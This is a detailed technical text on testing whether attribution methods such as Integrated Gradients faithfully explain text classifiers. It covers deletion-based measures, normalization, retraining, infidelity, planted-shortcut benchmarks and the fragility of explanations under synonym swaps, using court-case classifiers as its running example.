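IG scores every token, so the analyst has to decide how many tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average length of the human-marked rationales in the dataset, or average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. If deleting these shares lowers the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, the average is 0.224. Their formula also includes a bin 0 and divides by six, which lowers the score to 0.187 if nothing is deleted in that bin. This kind of average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).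 Some researchers instead delete one token at a time until none remain, so AOPC can refer to different quantities in different papers.

#### Normalizing by the output for a blank text

A probability of 0.80 for the rationale alone means little if the classifier gives nearly the same probability for a text with no words. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, therefore divide by the difference between the full text and a blank one. If the blank text gets 0.50 in the example, that difference is 0.40:

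normalized comprehensiveness = 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875

normalized sufficiency = 1 − 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.75

Higher is now better for both, and Carton and colleagues limit both scores to the range from 0 to 1.

Normalization matters most for classifiers that favor one class. A court classifier might give "violation" 0.85 for a blank text, because most of its training cases were violations, and 0.90 for one case. A meaningless rationale that gets 0.86 has a sufficiency of 0.04, which looks excellent, but its normalized sufficiency is only 0.20. Carton and colleagues found this problem in a classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia. The classifier predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty rationale seemed perfectly sufficient for that prediction.

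Dividing by a small difference also magnifies noise. In the court example, a change of 0.01 in the output for the rationale moves the normalized score by 0.20. The normalized score also depends on how the analyst makes the blank text. Carton and colleagues delete every token, while *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) uses a sequence of zeros. If the output for another kind of blank text were 0.40 instead of 0.50 in the first example, normalized comprehensiveness would fall to 0.70 and normalized sufficiency would rise to 0.80.

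### Why a random rationale is the right comparison

Deleting even a random fifth of a judgment may lower a classifier's confidence, so an attribution's scores should be compared with those of random rationales of the same length. In the example, the attribution has a comprehensiveness of 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0.10. These scores are much better than chance if the random rationales average 0.05 and 0.33, but barely better if they average 0.32 and 0.12. An analyst can draw 100 random rationales for each case and count how many do at least as well as the attribution's rationale.

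DeYoung and colleagues included random rankings in their results. The table shows scores, averaged over the five rationale sizes, for three tasks: classifying film reviews, checking claims against evidence (FEVER), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI).

| Ranking | Films, compr. | Films, suff. | FEVER, compr. | FEVER, suff. | e-SNLI, compr. | e-SNLI, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
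| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On FEVER, attention gets a sufficiency of 0.122, the same score as random words. On e-SNLI, the words that attention ranked highest preserved the model's confidence less well than random words did.

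The random words should resemble the rationale in form. If the rationale is a paragraph, it should be compared with other passages of the same length, because deleting scattered words breaks more sentences. If it consists mainly of nouns and verbs, a random selection full of "the" and "of" is too weak a baseline.

### Unnatural inputs

The most common objection to deletion tests, raised by Sundararajan and colleagues, is that the output may change only because the altered input is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for images. An image classifier was right on 76.68 per cent of normal test images, but its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent after they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant value. A new model trained on images altered in the same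 way reached 63.53 per cent, so the altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original model could not use it.

Comparing with random deletions is a partial answer. Both texts are then missing the same number of words, which cancels the average effect of the damage, but losing some words disrupts a text more than losing others. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) notes another reply, that a text can look like nonsense to people without invalidating the test, because the test is about the model. That is fair, but a text with words deleted can also be unfamiliar to the model.

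Analysts can also check whether the result depends on how they remove the words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, got similar sufficiency scores whether they deleted words or masked them. This is reassuring, although both methods could mislead in the same way.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids leaving gaps in the text by averaging over every possible replacement for a token, weighted by its probability in that context. Suppose the possible replacements for "handcuffed" are "arrested", "escorted" and "released", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the classifier gives "violation" 0.85, 0.80 and 0.40 for the resulting texts. The weighted average is 0.745, which is 0.155 below the 0.90 for the original text.

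The method was designed for text generators, which supply the probabilities of the replacements themselves. A court classifier would need a separate language model to supply them. The average also measures something different from deletion. If the case mentions handcuffs in several other places, "handcuffed" becomes by far the most likely word for the gap, and its score shrinks even if the classifier relies on it.

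### Why scores from different models are hard to compare

Edin and colleagues show that perfect attributions can get different scores on different models. They take two linear models, each with four inputs equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. Both models output 1, and their weights are the correct attributions.

Deleting the inputs one at a time, most important first, lowers the first model's output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores better because its output depends mostly on one input, although the attributions for both models are equally faithful.

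Interactions between inputs also change the range of possible scores. If either of two words is enough to trigger part of the output, deleting only one has no effect. If both are required, deleting one removes that whole part. In Edin and colleagues' examples, the average fall ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for a model where either word is enough, and from 0.65 to 0.925 for a model where both are required. The worst possible ranking for the second model therefore scores higher than the best possible ranking for the first.

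Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any order of deletion could produce for a given model and text, and to rescale:

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both linear models then get a comprehensiveness of 1. Trying every order is only feasible for very short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up the order one token at a time and keeps only the best few candidates.

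They tested 12 language models on five datasets with eight attribution methods, including IG and gradient-times-input. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Normalization often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. The rank correlation between the models' order before and after normalization, where 1 means no change, ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 for comprehensiveness. For the attribution methods, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Raw scores are therefore usually adequate for comparing IG with another method on one court classifier, but not for comparing how well IG explains two classifiers.

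The search needs about B × N² runs of the model, where B is the number of candidates it keeps and N is the number of tokens. With five candidates, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a data-center graphics processor. A case of 4,300 tokens would need about 92 million runs. Treating each of 60 paragraphs as one unit would cut this to 18,000, but would test only the paragraph scores.

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) measured how comprehensiveness and sufficiency change when attention layers are removed from a language model to make it cheaper to run. They used LIME and a SHAP method on five models and eight datasets, and removed up to 16 layers. The scores often got worse and sometimes fluctuated sharply, even where accuracy held steady. The researchers interpret this as a loss of faithfulness. But each removal produces a different model, and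 their formulas do not adjust for each model's range of possible scores. Part of the change may come from the models spreading their reliance over more words, as in the linear example. Either way, a court that installs a version of an audited classifier with layers removed can't assume that the old deletion scores still apply.

### Rationale length and redundant evidence

Longer rationales usually get better scores. The whole text is a perfectly sufficient rationale, and deleting it has at least as large an effect as deleting most other rationales. Kamp and colleagues saw this effect of length in a hate-speech dataset with several annotators. In all four of their models, rationales with every word that any annotator marked got better sufficiency scores than rationales with only the words that all annotators marked.

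Fixing the rationale length as a percentage makes methods comparable on one text, but 10 per cent is two words in a 20-word sentence and 430 tokens in a 4,300-token case. Edin and colleagues suggest that models use only a small part of a long text. If 40 tokens determine the output and every method ranks them in its top 430, all the methods will score about the same at 430 tokens or more. For court cases, testing short rationales, such as 10, 20 and 50 tokens, and reporting each result separately is more informative.

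To detect irrelevant words in a rationale, Carton and colleagues delete larger and larger random parts of it and record sufficiency and comprehensiveness at each stage. If sufficiency falls slowly, the rationale contains words that are irrelevant or that duplicate each other. If comprehensiveness also falls quickly, that suggests duplication, because the words returned to the rest of the text are enough to restore the prediction.

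Duplication can also hide important words. One Wikipedia comment in Carton and colleagues' data contained two personal attacks, but the annotator had marked only one. The marked attack had a comprehensiveness of 0.001 because the other one was enough for the classifier to detect an attack. Similarly, in a court case where "beaten" and "tortured" can stand in for each other, a rationale with only "beaten" would have poor comprehensiveness but good sufficiency. That combination is a reason to look for duplicates. Deleting both words together would reveal their importance, but the analyst has to know which words to group.

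### When the deletion token is also the baseline

Edin and colleagues used the mask token both as the baseline for IG and as the replacement for deleted words, so IG explained the same kind of change that the test measured. Gradient-times-input has an implicit baseline of zero, which did not match the replacement. IG may deserve a higher score for explaining how the model responds to masks, but that score would be weak evidence that IG is better at explaining how the model responds to missing information in general.

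An analyst can check whether the test favors attributions whose baseline matches the replacement token. For example, they can compute IG with a mask baseline and with a padding baseline, then test each set of scores with both mask and padding replacements. If each version does better only when the replacement matches its baseline, the result reflects the match. If the mask version does better with both replacements, the case for it is stronger.

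A deletion test can also favor methods that work by deletion, such as occlusion and LIME. Edin and colleagues cite critics who regard the tests as attribution methods too, so a high score may show only that the method resembles the test. Their own beam search, for example, finds an order of words with near-perfect comprehensiveness because that is what it searches for.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to solve the problem of unnatural inputs. The analyst computes attributions for every training and test example, replaces the top 10 per cent of features with an uninformative value, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered data, then repeats the process with larger percentages. Because each new model is trained on examples altered in the same way, the altered test examples resemble its training data. If accuracy falls quickly, the removed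 features contained information that the rest did not.

On three large image datasets, with five training runs for each setting, IG and the other basic methods did no better than random selection. IG used a black baseline and 25 steps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on a smaller image dataset, where accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels that IG ranked highest had been removed.

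These results don't show that IG was unfaithful to the original models. Neighboring pixels often carry the same information, so a retrained model can use the ones that remain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR tests a series of retrained models, so it gives more information about which features matter in the dataset than about the model being explained.

Hooker and colleagues support ROAR with an artificial example that shows the difference. Their data have 16 features, all containing the same source of noise, and only four carry information about the label. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining is misleading. But a linear model can use the 12 features to estimate the shared noise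 and subtract it, as with the suppressor variables described earlier. If the original model did this, the test without retraining correctly showed that it relied on those features, even though ROAR correctly showed that a new model could manage without them.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also warns that when a model is retrained on images with pixels removed, the positions of the missing pixels can give it clues. In court cases, IG might lead the analyst to mask "beaten" in one group of cases and "released" in another. A new classifier could then learn the outcome from the positions of the masks, such as between "was" and "by police officers". Accuracy would stay high, so a correct attribution would get a poor score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR persistently favors blurry attribution maps.

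For text, Carton and colleagues did the reverse and trained RoBERTa only on the words that people had marked. On four of six datasets, this model was more accurate on such words than a model trained on full texts. On three of those four, it was also more accurate than a model trained and tested on full texts. A poor sufficiency score can therefore mean that the original model handles fragments badly, even though the fragments contain enough information.

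ROAR suits a developer who is deciding which parts of a case file a future classifier needs, although five deletion levels with five training runs each require 25 new classifiers for every attribution method. ROAR is the wrong test for a court that wants to know what its current classifier relies on.

### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which words rank highest. If IG doubled all its scores, neither measure would change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the sizes of the scores as well. Let I be a random change to the input x, φ the attributions per unit of input, and f the model's output:

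infidelity = average of [I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

The product I · φ is the change in output that the attributions predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. A smaller gap between the two is better. When the perturbation I moves whole words to the IG baseline, the predicted change is the sum of those words' IG scores.

Suppose "beaten" scores 2.0 and "detained" scores 1.0. Removing "beaten" lowers the logit by 1.6, removing "detained" lowers it by 1.0, and removing both lowers it by 3.0. The drops predicted from the scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 3.0, so the squared errors are 0.16, 0 and 0, and infidelity, their mean, is about 0.05. Doubling both scores would leave the ranking unchanged but raise infidelity to about 5.3.

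The result depends on which changes the analyst includes. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods are each the best possible for some choice:

- If the only change is to move the whole input to a fixed baseline, every complete method has an infidelity of zero. IG passes automatically, but so does any useless method that happens to be complete.
- If each change sets one feature to zero, the best scores are those of occlusion.
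- If the changes are tiny movements of single features, the best attribution is the gradient.
- If the changes remove groups of features, with a particular weight for each group size, the best scores are Shapley values.

Testing attributions by removing one word at a time therefore guarantees that occlusion will score best. An audit should test changes that matter to its readers, such as removing whole allegations or replacing one circumstance with another.

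Infidelity doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs if the changes are deletions, and it also handles redundant words poorly. Suppose a text contains both "beaten" and "tortured", and either word is enough to add 1 to the logit. Removing one has no effect, and removing both lowers the logit by 1. If the analyst weights the three possible deletions equally, the best score for each word is 1/3, which gives an infidelity of 1/9. No pair of scores can bring infidelity to zero, because each score would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 1. Part of a poor result may therefore come from describing this model with one number per word.

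### What a sufficiency score says about the context

Kamp and colleagues tested whether a low sufficiency score identifies an informative rationale. Their rationales were words that people had marked in six datasets, for tasks such as detecting hate speech and recognizing arguments. For each task they trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, all with 110 to 160 million parameters, three times each. They then trained versions with an added penalty for attention to words outside the rationale. If low scores indicate informative rationales, this training should help most where the scores are low.

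Across the datasets, the correlation for BERT was −0.49, which is in the expected direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none. For individual texts, the relationship was absent or reversed, and models tended to classify the texts with the highest sufficiency scores more accurately. Kamp and colleagues compared the top and bottom tenths of texts by sufficiency score, in the task where the added training had helped each model most. With that training, the gap in accuracy was 75 percentage points for GPT-Neo, 62 for BERT, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

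They conclude that sufficiency captures the influence of the words outside the rationale, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". The formula supports this reading, because rationales that are equally strong by themselves can get different scores in different contexts. Suppose the rationales in two court cases each get a probability of 0.80 alone. In the first case, the remaining facts also favor the applicant, so the full text gets 0.90 and sufficiency is 0.10. In the second, they favor the government, so the full text gets 0.60 and sufficiency is −0.20.

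The accuracy gaps are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. Kamp and colleagues measured the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses the predicted label. If a model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.20 on the full text, sufficiency cannot exceed 0.20. Very high scores are possible only when the model is confident in the correct label, so it will misclassify few of the texts with such scores. It still makes sense to report the probability for the rationale alone next to the difference, because the difference depends on the strength of both the rationale and the context.

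Sufficiency may also fail to distinguish between attribution methods. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with IG, gradient-times-input and attention on Llama-2-13b, a language model, using short prompts to complete, such as "Audible.com is owned by". Masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest had a clearly larger effect on the probability of the right answer than masking those chosen by the other methods, but all the methods scored about equally on sufficiency. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because most methods keep the few decisive tokens. Their scores also use the absolute change in probability, so a deletion that raises it from 0.40 to 0.60 counts as much as one that lowers it from 0.40 to 0.20. Court cases contain facts on both sides, so their scores have to include the direction of the change.

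### Choosing a measure when the results conflict

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. A small example shows how this happens with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose a classifier starts at 0.50, adds 0.30 if the text contains "beaten", "tortured" or both, and adds 0.10 if it contains "detained". A text with all three words gets 0.90.

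| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability of it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beaten" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "detained" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Comprehensiveness favors "detained" and sufficiency favors "beaten". Both scores are correct descriptions of the classifier.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because a highlighted word has no fixed meaning. It can mean that the model needed the word, that the word was enough for the prediction, or that the output would change by a certain amount without it. The analyst has to decide which meaning applies in a given setting and choose a measure that tests it. Their example is the notice in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. They find that the legal rules settle only some of the choices involved in testing such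 notices.

The same approach works for a court classifier. An auditor who wants to know whether the prediction would stay the same without a paragraph about the applicant's nationality should delete that paragraph or, preferably, replace it with a neutral one. A lawyer who is given five highlighted paragraphs as the grounds for a prediction should test whether the classifier makes the same prediction from those five alone. If a report states that "handcuffed" contributed 2.6 of a 3.0 change in the logit, ranking tests are not enough, and the analyst should check how well the scores predict the size of actual changes.

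## Testing attributions where the right answer is known

In a deletion test on a real classifier, the analyst does not know which words the classifier relies on. The analyst can instead build a case where the answer is known, for example by training a classifier on data where an invented word decides the label, and check whether an attribution method ranks that word first. Sarpong and Commey point out that this provides a controlled standard for what the model relies on, unlike passages marked by people.

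### Planting a shortcut

The planted-token test that Bastings and colleagues published in 2021, and used to compare logits with probabilities, has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut. They used three. In the single-token version, the invented token "#0" or "#1" gives the label. In the context version, these tokens count only if another invented token appears in the same text. In the ordered-pair version, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.
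2. Build the data. Draw a random text from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label by the shortcut, whatever the text says. These additions made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, also insert one token alone into some ordinary texts and keep their labels. Build a separate test set in which every text contains the full shortcut.
3. Train one model on the original data and another on the extended data, and check that both do about equally well on ordinary texts.
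4. Confirm that the second model relies on the shortcut.
5. Compute the attributions.
6. Measure how highly each method ranks the planted tokens.

The fourth step justifies treating the planted tokens as the right answer. The BERT models trained on the extended data classified at least 99.7 per cent of the shortcut texts correctly. Models trained on the original data classified only 50 per cent of the same texts correctly, no better than guessing, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

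Bastings and colleagues used two measures. Precision is the share of the planted tokens ranked first, for a single token, or in the top two, for a pair. Mean rank is the average depth in the ranking needed to find all of them.

IG was tested in eight settings, combining two outputs (probability or logit), two baselines (zero vectors or mask tokens) and two numbers of steps (100 or 1,000). The table gives precision for BERT on short film reviews (SST2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments. The first row covers four settings because they gave the same results. The last two rows are for the L2 norm of the plain gradient and for LIME with 3,000 altered copies of each text.

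| Method | SST2, single | SST2, context | SST2, order | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, order | Wikipedia, single | Wikipedia, context | Wikipedia, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| IG, mask, logit, 100 steps | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| IG, mask, logit, 1,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
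| IG, mask, probability, 100 steps | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| IG, mask, probability, 1,000 steps | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

IG always did better than a random ranking, which scored between 0 and 0.10. But even in its best setting, it missed the single token in about 30% of short reviews and Wikipedia comments. Extra steps helped noticeably only for the context shortcut in film reviews when IG was applied to the probability.

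The best method depended on the model. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. The L2 norm ranked the single token first in only 37 per cent of Wikipedia comments, and its precision on the two-token shortcuts was between 0.50 and 0.56. IG with a zero baseline, explaining the logit, scored 0.99 or more on single tokens and 0.67 to 0.95 on pairs. IG, gradient-times-input and LIME each scored highest on some of the six combinations with two planted tokens. Each model was trained only once, so small differences mean little, but no ranking of methods held for both types of network.

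#### When a planted token should score below zero

A precision of 0.50 on a two-token shortcut can mean that a method always finds one token and never the other. The mean ranks suggest that something like this happened with IG. For the context shortcut in Wikipedia comments, finding both tokens meant going 63 places down the best IG ranking on average. It meant going 36 places down a random order, though that figure comes from the LSTM version of the test, which split the comments into tokens differently. IG therefore probably placed one of the tokens near the bottom.

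That may have been correct. Suppose that in a text with "#0" before "#1", the first token adds 3 to the logit for its own label and the second adds 1 to the logit for the other label. The model predicts the right label with a lead of 2. An accurate signed score for the second token is negative, so it comes last when tokens are ranked from strongest support for the prediction to strongest opposition. The L2 norm has no sign, so it would put both tokens at the top. The fourth step confirms that the model uses both tokens, but not that both push towards the prediction. This does not explain IG's misses on single tokens.

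Bastings and colleagues recommended the L2 norm over more complex methods for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT. With a court classifier, an analyst could use the norm to find a suspicious word, then use a signed method or a counterfactual swap to see which outcome the word favors.

### Weaker shortcuts and decisive examples

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted milder shortcuts than an invented token that determines the label. They trained the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. With the names in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, putting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews cut accuracy from 84 to 54 per cent, so the name strongly influenced the model's predictions but did not always determine them.

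The name did not always decide the result, so Eshuijs and colleagues had no reason to expect it to rank first every time. They compared the size of its score with that of a random name in the same reviews, and measured how well each method separated the two sets of scores. LIME and their own method both did this better than IG. Their own method had an advantage, because they designed it after finding out which parts of such models process the names, but LIME did not. They ignored the signs of the scores, so signs cannot explain IG's weaker result.

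*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tests attribution on in-context learning, in which a language model works out a task from examples in its prompt. In each prompt, one example settles an ambiguity. If "aa" becomes "aaaa", the rule could be to add two letters or to double them. An example in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two. The paper adds up the token scores for each example and checks whether the decisive example has the highest total.

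Across six tasks and six models, IG was the least accurate of the gradient-based methods, and the norm of the plain gradient was usually the most accurate. The gradient-based methods tended to be less accurate on larger models, but their accuracy stayed about the same or improved as the prompt grew from 10 examples to 100.

The comparison was slightly uneven because IG explained only the probability of the right answer, whereas the other methods explained the difference between the right answer and the one that the rival rule would give. The model also did not always need the decisive example. When Ye and colleagues removed it in one task, the smallest model still got 98 per cent of the answers right if it already favored the correct rule, but only 0.5 per cent if it did not. If the model already favored the correct rule, a low score for the decisive example would be faithful. Checking that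 the model fails without the planted evidence, as in the shortcut test, would have excluded these prompts.

A more favorable 2025 workshop paper by Datta, Wang and colleagues, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, reported that IG reliably captures how much individual examples influence a prediction. Later examples generally scored higher under both IG and methods that don't use gradients, which is some evidence that the models do give later examples more weight. Together, the two studies suggest that IG's faithfulness on prompts depends on the task and the prompt's format, so neither establishes how well IG performs on a statement of facts.

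### Text mosaics

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) avoids invented tokens by joining real texts of different classes into a "mosaic", such as two positive and two negative film reviews in random order. Each mosaic contains only texts that the classifier labels correctly when given each one separately. When a method explains the "positive" output, its positive scores should fall in the positive reviews and its negative scores in the negative ones.

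The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution whose sign matches the class of the text it falls on, after adjusting for the length of each text. If the positive reviews receive 0.30 of positive and 0.05 of negative attribution, and the negative reviews receive 0.10 of positive and 0.15 of negative, the score is (0.30 + 0.15)/0.60 = 0.75. Random attributions score about 0.5.

Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT, using thousands of mosaics from SST2, IMDB and a set of tweets labeled with six emotions. IG averaged 0.918 on SST2, 0.830 on IMDB and 0.943 on the tweets, while LIME averaged 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845. The other four methods, including gradient-times-input, scored about 0.5 on all three tasks. After considering computing time, Mariotti and colleagues judged IG the best overall, although LIME scored higher on IMDB. Their IG baseline consisted of "unknown"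 tokens, which stand for words outside the vocabulary, and they added steps until the error in the total was below 1 per cent.

The two tests reward different things, which may explain why this result looks like the reverse of the planted-shortcut results for BERT. The shortcut test rewards ranking the exact planted token first. A mosaic tests whether a method credits reviews of the right class. The L2 norm could not do well on it, because a score that is never negative credits reviews of both classes. Any word in the right review counts, so a method that spread its credit evenly over every word of the positive reviews, including "the" and "of", could get a perfect score. A high TextFocus score is therefore better evidence that IG picks out the right passages than that it ranks the words within them correctly.

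The right answer is also less certain than with a planted token. A favorable review may criticize the acting, and negative scores for that criticism would be faithful but count as errors. This problem would be worse with court cases, because the label applies to the whole case and a "violation" case can contain many paragraphs that favor the government. An analyst could build mosaics from paragraphs that the classifier clearly assigns to one outcome when given each alone, but a classifier trained on full cases may produce odd predictions for single paragraphs.

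### Randomizing labels and weights

Researchers can also build a test in which no token deserves more credit than another. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on artificial sequences of 20 tokens, such as periods and commas in random order, with random labels. The models had nothing to learn and predicted new labels no better than chance. Over many sequences, the highest-scoring token should therefore appear equally often in every position.

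All six attribution methods favored certain tokens or positions. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient very often ranked the first token highest. IG was more balanced across positions but scored periods above commas. These patterns differed between training runs by more than random noise could explain. A model that has learned nothing useful still computes something, so this one may really have responded more to periods, as its IG scores suggest. But Kamp and colleagues argue that, because the methods give different results for the same model, they must add some bias of their own. An analyst can run a similar test on a court classifier by retraining it on shuffled outcomes, then give less weight in the real explanations to words that still score high, such as those at the start of each chunk.

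Another check, which requires no retraining, is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones and recompute the attributions. When Mariotti and colleagues did this for IG on SST2 mosaics, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so the direction of the IG scores depended on what the model had learned.

Passing this check does not show that the scores are correct, because IG scores with every sign reversed would change just as much when the weights changed. Failing it is more informative. If an untrained network produces nearly the same highlighting, the highlighting comes from the text, the baseline or the network's design, so it can't be evidence of what the classifier learned about court cases.

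IG can fail in part because it multiplies each average gradient by the distance from the baseline. With random gradients, a token four times as far from the baseline as another will tend to have a score about four times as large. These distances stay the same if the analyst leaves the word embeddings unchanged, so a display of only the scores' sizes may look similar for the trained network and for one with random weights. It is worth comparing the signed scores and the sizes separately.

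Researchers have also compared trained models that differ only in their random starting weights, as Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) did in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. A follow-up, *More Than Words* (2021), scored whole sentences as well as tokens. For BERT on IMDB, with SHAP attributions, the top quarter of sentences was the same for both models in 53 per cent of cases. Sentence scores were usually more consistent than token scores across starting weights, including with IG. But with IG, sentence scores were less useful than token scores for distinguishing a trained model from an untrained one.

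IG may highlight different tokens for two such models without being wrong, because the models may compute different functions. Similar highlighting suggests that both models learned the same pattern from the data, or that IG has a bias that affects both results. A court that retrains its classifier every year should be prepared for the explanations to change even if the accuracy stays the same.

### Small changes of wording

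If replacing "film" with "movie" doesn't change the prediction, most readers would expect the explanation to stay much the same. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for swaps that change the explanation but not the prediction. Their program replaces important words with near-synonyms of the same part of speech, discards any change that alters the predicted label, and keeps the swap that changes the attributions most. They also picked swaps at random from the permitted ones. The table shows the average rank correlation on SST2 between the IG scores before and after the swaps, where 1 means the same order. They computed IG with a padding baseline and 50 steps.

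| Share of words changed | DistilBERT, worst swaps | DistilBERT, random swaps | RoBERTa, worst swaps | RoBERTa, random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Sinha and colleagues counted negative correlations as zero, so the true averages may be lower. LIME was about as unstable. Its correlation for DistilBERT was 0.64 when the worst swaps changed up to 10 per cent of the words, and 0.23 when they changed 40 to 50 per cent. Extra training against misleading inputs did not help either. BERT trained this way had IG correlations of 0.53 and 0.14 for the same two ranges.

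A prediction can change substantially even when the label stays the same. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick". The model called both negative, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57, so the gap between the two class logits fell from 3.9 to 0.3. Attributions that satisfy completeness have to change when the output changes that much. The RoBERTa results are harder to explain this way, because that model's average confidence stayed at 0.98 through four swaps while the order of the IG scores still shifted. An audit should require the label to stay the same and the logit to stay nearly constant.

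Even when the model's output stays the same, attributions that change after a synonym swap may faithfully reflect instability in the model. If a classifier processes "film" and "flick" differently but happens to give the same output, the attributions should differ. Failing the test shows that the explanation applies only to the exact wording, whatever the cause. Passing shows only that the attributions are consistent. A method that scored every token by its position would pass perfectly, since swapping words leaves the positions unchanged.

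Legal texts also need stricter rules about which words count as synonyms. "Arrested" and "stopped" may be close in an embedding space, but whether the police arrested a person can decide which legal protections apply. Changes such as a different date format are safer, and a lawyer should check the rest. The instability also matters outside the audit. Sinha and colleagues warn that someone could choose wording that shifts an explanation away from the relevant words. A party who drafts part of a case file could do this without changing the predicted outcome, so a court that monitors only the predictions would not notice.

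### From one planted word to a long case

Finding a single planted token is weak evidence that a method can find legal facts spread over many pages. In the 2021 results for BERT, IG with a mask baseline found the single token in 99 per cent of the longer film reviews. With the context shortcut in such reviews, its precision fell to 0.62, and a reader had to go 110 places down the ranking to find both tokens. Even the L2 norm had its lowest score on this test. On the LSTM, gradient-times-input fell from 1.00 to 0.35. Those reviews average roughly 200 tokens, a small fraction of the length of a typical court case.

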